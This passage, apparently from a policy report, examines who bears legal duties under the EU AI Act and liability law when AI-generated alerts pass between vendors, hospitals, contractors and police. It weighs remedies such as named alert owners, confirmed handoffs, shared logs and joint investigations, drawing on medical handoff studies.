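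| Organisation | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Provider | Design for oversight, give instructions, report serious incidents |
| Hospital | Deployer | Choose competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs |
| Contractor | Unclear | Depends on whose authority it works under |
| Police | Probably none | None arising from the telephone call |

The same nurses could do the same work under any of three arrangements, but their legal duties and those of the institutions around them may differ. If the hospital sets the contractor's rules and can overrule its nurses, the contractor is probably using the software under the hospital's authority, and the hospital is the deployer. If the contractor serves many hospitals and decides for itself which alerts to pass on, the contractor looks much more like a deployer too. If the vendor hires the contractor and sells the screening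 as part of the product, as Omnilert does with its monitoring staff, Article 25's rule on written agreements may apply instead.

The police are probably not a deployer, because they receive the system's output without using the system. The Act distinguishes between using a system and using its output. It covers some providers and deployers outside the Union when people inside the Union use a system's output, but it doesn't call those people deployers. The police might count as deployers if officers had their own login and could search or adjust the alerts. At Kenwood High School, county police staff received Omnilert's alerts directly and helped to cancel one, so their role fell somewhere between receiving the output and using the system.

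This gives police forces a reason to avoid proper access to a system. A force with access may take on duties, while one that relies on telephone calls avoids them but knows less about each alert. Such a force also has no right under the Act to the provider's instructions, which should state how accurate the system is. The woman also has fewer rights, because the Act lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but the force that decided not to visit her would not be a deployer.

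Still, a narrow definition of "deployer" is reasonable. If everyone who heard about an AI alert became a deployer, an emergency operator would need instructions and trained overseers for software that their force had never chosen. Lighter duties would suit recipients better, such as recording the alert, saying whether they accept it, and reporting what they found.

The European Commission could clarify some of this. The Omnibus requires it to write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 25, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned guidance on responsibilities along the value chain.

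A school might have even fewer obligations than the hospital. The list's education entries cover matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams, not weapons. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk under the list only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses. A camera system may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if the vendor sells it as a way to warn school staff about guns, but inside them if the vendor sells it as a way to dispatch police.

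The draft guidelines close two loopholes. Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, and according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the Commission may assess several AI components as a whole when they work together. But neither rule treats the organisations in the chain as a single entity for assigning duties.

### Who must report a failure between two bodies

Perhaps nobody has to report the missed call in the example. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. The provider has to report it only after finding a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Here the software worked, and the harm followed from how the police handled a correct alert.

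A broad reading of "indirectly" might cover the case, since the software's design may have made alerts easy to misunderstand. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that the threshold for a serious incident would be hard to apply uniformly. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft that September.

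If the software had missed the danger, the duty would be clearer. The hospital would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider would have to report within 15 days of either it or the hospital becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone had died. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that only providers of high-risk systems have the main reporting duty under Article 73. But a deployer that can't reach the provider must report in its place.

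These deadlines depend on somebody reporting back. Suppose the partner attacks the woman on 1 March and the hospital hears of it from the police on 1 May. If the provider also knew nothing until then, its report is due on 16 May, 76 days after the attack. If the police never tell the hospital and she is treated elsewhere, the reporting period may never start.

After a report, the provider must investigate and correct the problem without delay. It can examine its software, but it has no power to question the contractor's nurse or listen to the police recording. If the vendor built the software on its own general-purpose AI model, the EU's AI Office would usually supervise the vendor, while a national authority supervised the hospital. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

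Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that one incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A gap in this reporting duty would also matter for alerts, because one model can power detectors sold by many vendors.

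### What compensation law adds

Fining a vendor doesn't compensate the victim. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person can claim compensation from the manufacturer for injury, medically recognised psychological harm or property damage caused by a defective product, without having to prove negligence. The directive applies to products, including software and AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

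Two rules in the directive suit alert chains well. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court deciding whether the product is defective must consider any failure to prevent that damage. The manufacturer also can't pay the victim less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective detector and a careless contractor together cause €200,000 of harm, the victim can claim the full amount from the detector's manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the contractor under national law.

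However, the directive doesn't help if the product worked. The woman in the example would have to sue the hospital, the contractor or the police under national law, and show that a different response would have protected her. A detector that misses one danger in 20 may not be defective either if its maker advertised that rate. The directive also doesn't compensate people for loss of liberty alone, such as a night in a cell because of a wrong match.

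The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system to produce an output or fail to produce one. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law.

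The withdrawn proposal would have done little for most alert chains, though. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person's decision then caused the damage. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace the harm to that person in the usual way. Noeline Dalzell's case, which involved no AI, shows why this was optimistic. Even a coroner with the power to question every agency couldn't establish why police had failed to execute a warrant.

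### What contracts hide

A hospital can oversee a system only if it knows the system's weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why it may not know them. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several companies' technologies interact, and appear only when somebody uses them together.

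Human handoffs can interact in the same way. A vendor might lower its threshold because it knows nurses will screen the alerts. The contractor might tell its nurses to discard more doubtful cases because the police have complained about false alerts. Each change is reasonable on its own, but unless the companies tell one another, the hospital won't know which dangers now reach the police.

Reed and colleagues propose that the organisation using the AI remain primarily responsible, but that its suppliers share responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, but the proposal would still hold suppliers partly responsible. It would be difficult to apply if outsiders could not see what each company knew.

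Public information reveals little of this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts relationships between about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. The map starts from 36 major model developers, so it is most complete around them, and the paper warns that public documents omit private deals. Such a map might show whose model a triage vendor uses, but probably not how fast a local contractor must call the police or whether its contract limits what it pays after a mistake.

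*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The hospital can stop using the software or demand a correction under its contract. The patient is in the weakest position because they have no contract with the vendor or the contractor and may not know that either was involved.

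Companies could disclose a lot without revealing their code. An organisation that receives an alert mostly needs to know how often the system's alerts turn out to be true, what the sender has already checked, and which kinds of danger the system tends to miss.

### One named owner

One remedy is to make a named person or organisation responsible for following an alert from the first warning to the outcome. Nobody does this for electronic tagging in England and Wales. The EU has a similar arrangement within AI companies. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), makers of general-purpose models who follow the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing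 power.

A company's management can enforce those assignments. In a chain of institutions, the owner would have to persuade people who work for someone else.

Cancer care offers some evidence that this can still work. An abnormal screening result resembles an alert because a patient may pass through several clinics before anyone confirms or rules out cancer. *Impact of Patient Navigation on Timely Cancer Care* (Freund et al., 2014) covered 10,521 people with abnormal results at American centres. Some had a "navigator", who helped them overcome whatever was delaying their care. In the first 90 days, navigators made no difference to how quickly people got a definite answer. From then until the end of the first year, people with a navigator got one at about one and a half times the rate of those without.

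The navigators seem to have helped most with stalled cases. An owner for Dalzell's case might have noticed that The Orange Door had never sent its referral, or that police had not executed the warrant. But checking progress every few weeks would not help when a man is already on his way to a woman's house.

The main objection is that everyone else will blame the owner. A hospital liaison officer who has called the police four times could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, especially if the other organisations do less because somebody else is in charge. To make the role fair, the owner would need a right to an answer within a fixed time and a senior official at each organisation to whom they could escalate a refusal. A forum should then judge the owner on whether they pursued the alert properly, not on whether the harm occurred.

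### Alerts that stay open

A cheaper remedy is to keep each alert open on the sender's screen until a named person at the receiving organisation accepts it. If nobody accepts it in time, the system contacts someone else. In the hospital example, the police operator would have had to accept or refuse responsibility for a visit, and the nurse would have seen the answer.

Hospitals have long asked the person who takes a telephone call about an urgent test result to repeat the message. *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) reports 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%, which the caller could correct at once. Repeating the message is an easy way to catch a wrong name or number, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the message.

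In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in the American health service for veterans. Clinicians failed to acknowledge 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% of all the alerts had no timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was missing nearly as often after acknowledged alerts (7.3%) as after unacknowledged ones (9.7%). Somebody had acknowledged the alert in about 71 of the 92 cases without timely follow-up.

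Confirming receipt is therefore a weak safeguard if it means only that someone opened a message. The study also found that alerts sent to two clinicians had roughly double the odds of not being followed up in time, perhaps because each clinician left it to the other. The odds were much lower when the radiologist telephoned. The researchers didn't assign these methods at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that an alert should go to one person, who confirms what they will do and by when.

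Better handoffs can reduce harm inside hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that taught trainee doctors a standard way to hand over patients, in which the receiving doctor summarises what they have heard. Medical errors fell by 23%. The programme also included training and observation, so the summary alone can't explain the drop. The doctors also shared an employer and a profession, so the result may not apply to handoffs between institutions.

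The time needed for confirmation depends on the number of false alerts. Suppose confirmation halves the share of true alerts lost at each of the five handoffs in the worked example at the start, from 5% to 2.5%. About 84 true alerts would then arrive instead of 74, and staff would have to confirm about 2,400 messages. At two minutes each, that is 80 hours of work, or eight hours for each additional true alert that arrives. This would be well worth it if staff kept reading the alerts, but a rushed reviewer may learn to click "accept" on everything.

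### Shared logs

If every organisation recorded its steps in a common log, an investigator could see when an alert was passed on and who last accepted it. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) lists data loggers, which work like an aircraft's flight recorder, among the technologies proposed for making AI accountable. Unlike a flight recorder's data, which is all stored on one aircraft, an alert chain's records are spread across several organisations' systems.

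The AI Act's logs would help with only part of this, because they record what the AI system did, not what the police operator typed. The six-month minimum for keeping them is also short. The inquests took place more than four years after Dalzell died and more than three and a half years after Dannielle Finlay-Jones died. An organisation that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them long before a coroner asked for them.

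The most serious objection to a shared log is privacy. If 1,000 of every 1,095 alerts are false, the log would mostly spread suspicions about people who had done nothing. It would have put the name of Mark, the father whose medical photographs Google reported, in more databases. A safer design would share only an alert's number, times, status and handlers, and leave the details with the organisations that need them. Investigators could request the rest after serious harm. The log could also carry cancellations, and one might have reached the officers at Kenwood if the principal had passed on the alert's number.

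A log also makes it easier to discipline whoever handled the alert last. Staff who fear this may accept fewer alerts or record less of what they really thought.

### Joint investigation

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider investigates its own system. After a plane crash, by contrast, one independent authority can examine the airline, the manufacturer and air traffic control together. The manufacturer usually takes part but doesn't lead. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of the investigation and restrict the use of witness statements in other proceedings.

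An authority like this could have looked at both sides of each handoff at Kenwood, including the text messages and the call to the police. Bagave and colleagues argue for joint accountability in health care partly because it could discourage scapegoating. Flying has become far safer under this kind of investigation, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, so it is hard to know how much the investigations contributed.

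Investigating every lost alert would be too expensive. An authority could investigate deaths and serious injuries, along with a random sample of other alerts, including those that ended well. The sample would show how often the chain fails, which inquests can't do. The authority would need access to police files and medical records, and many governments would hesitate to give one body that much access.

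Aviation's protection for witnesses also conflicts with what many families want. A nurse or police operator may speak more honestly if nobody can use their words against them, but the family's lawyers may then be unable to use the best evidence of what went wrong. Families would still need a court or regulator that could gather its own evidence and impose consequences.
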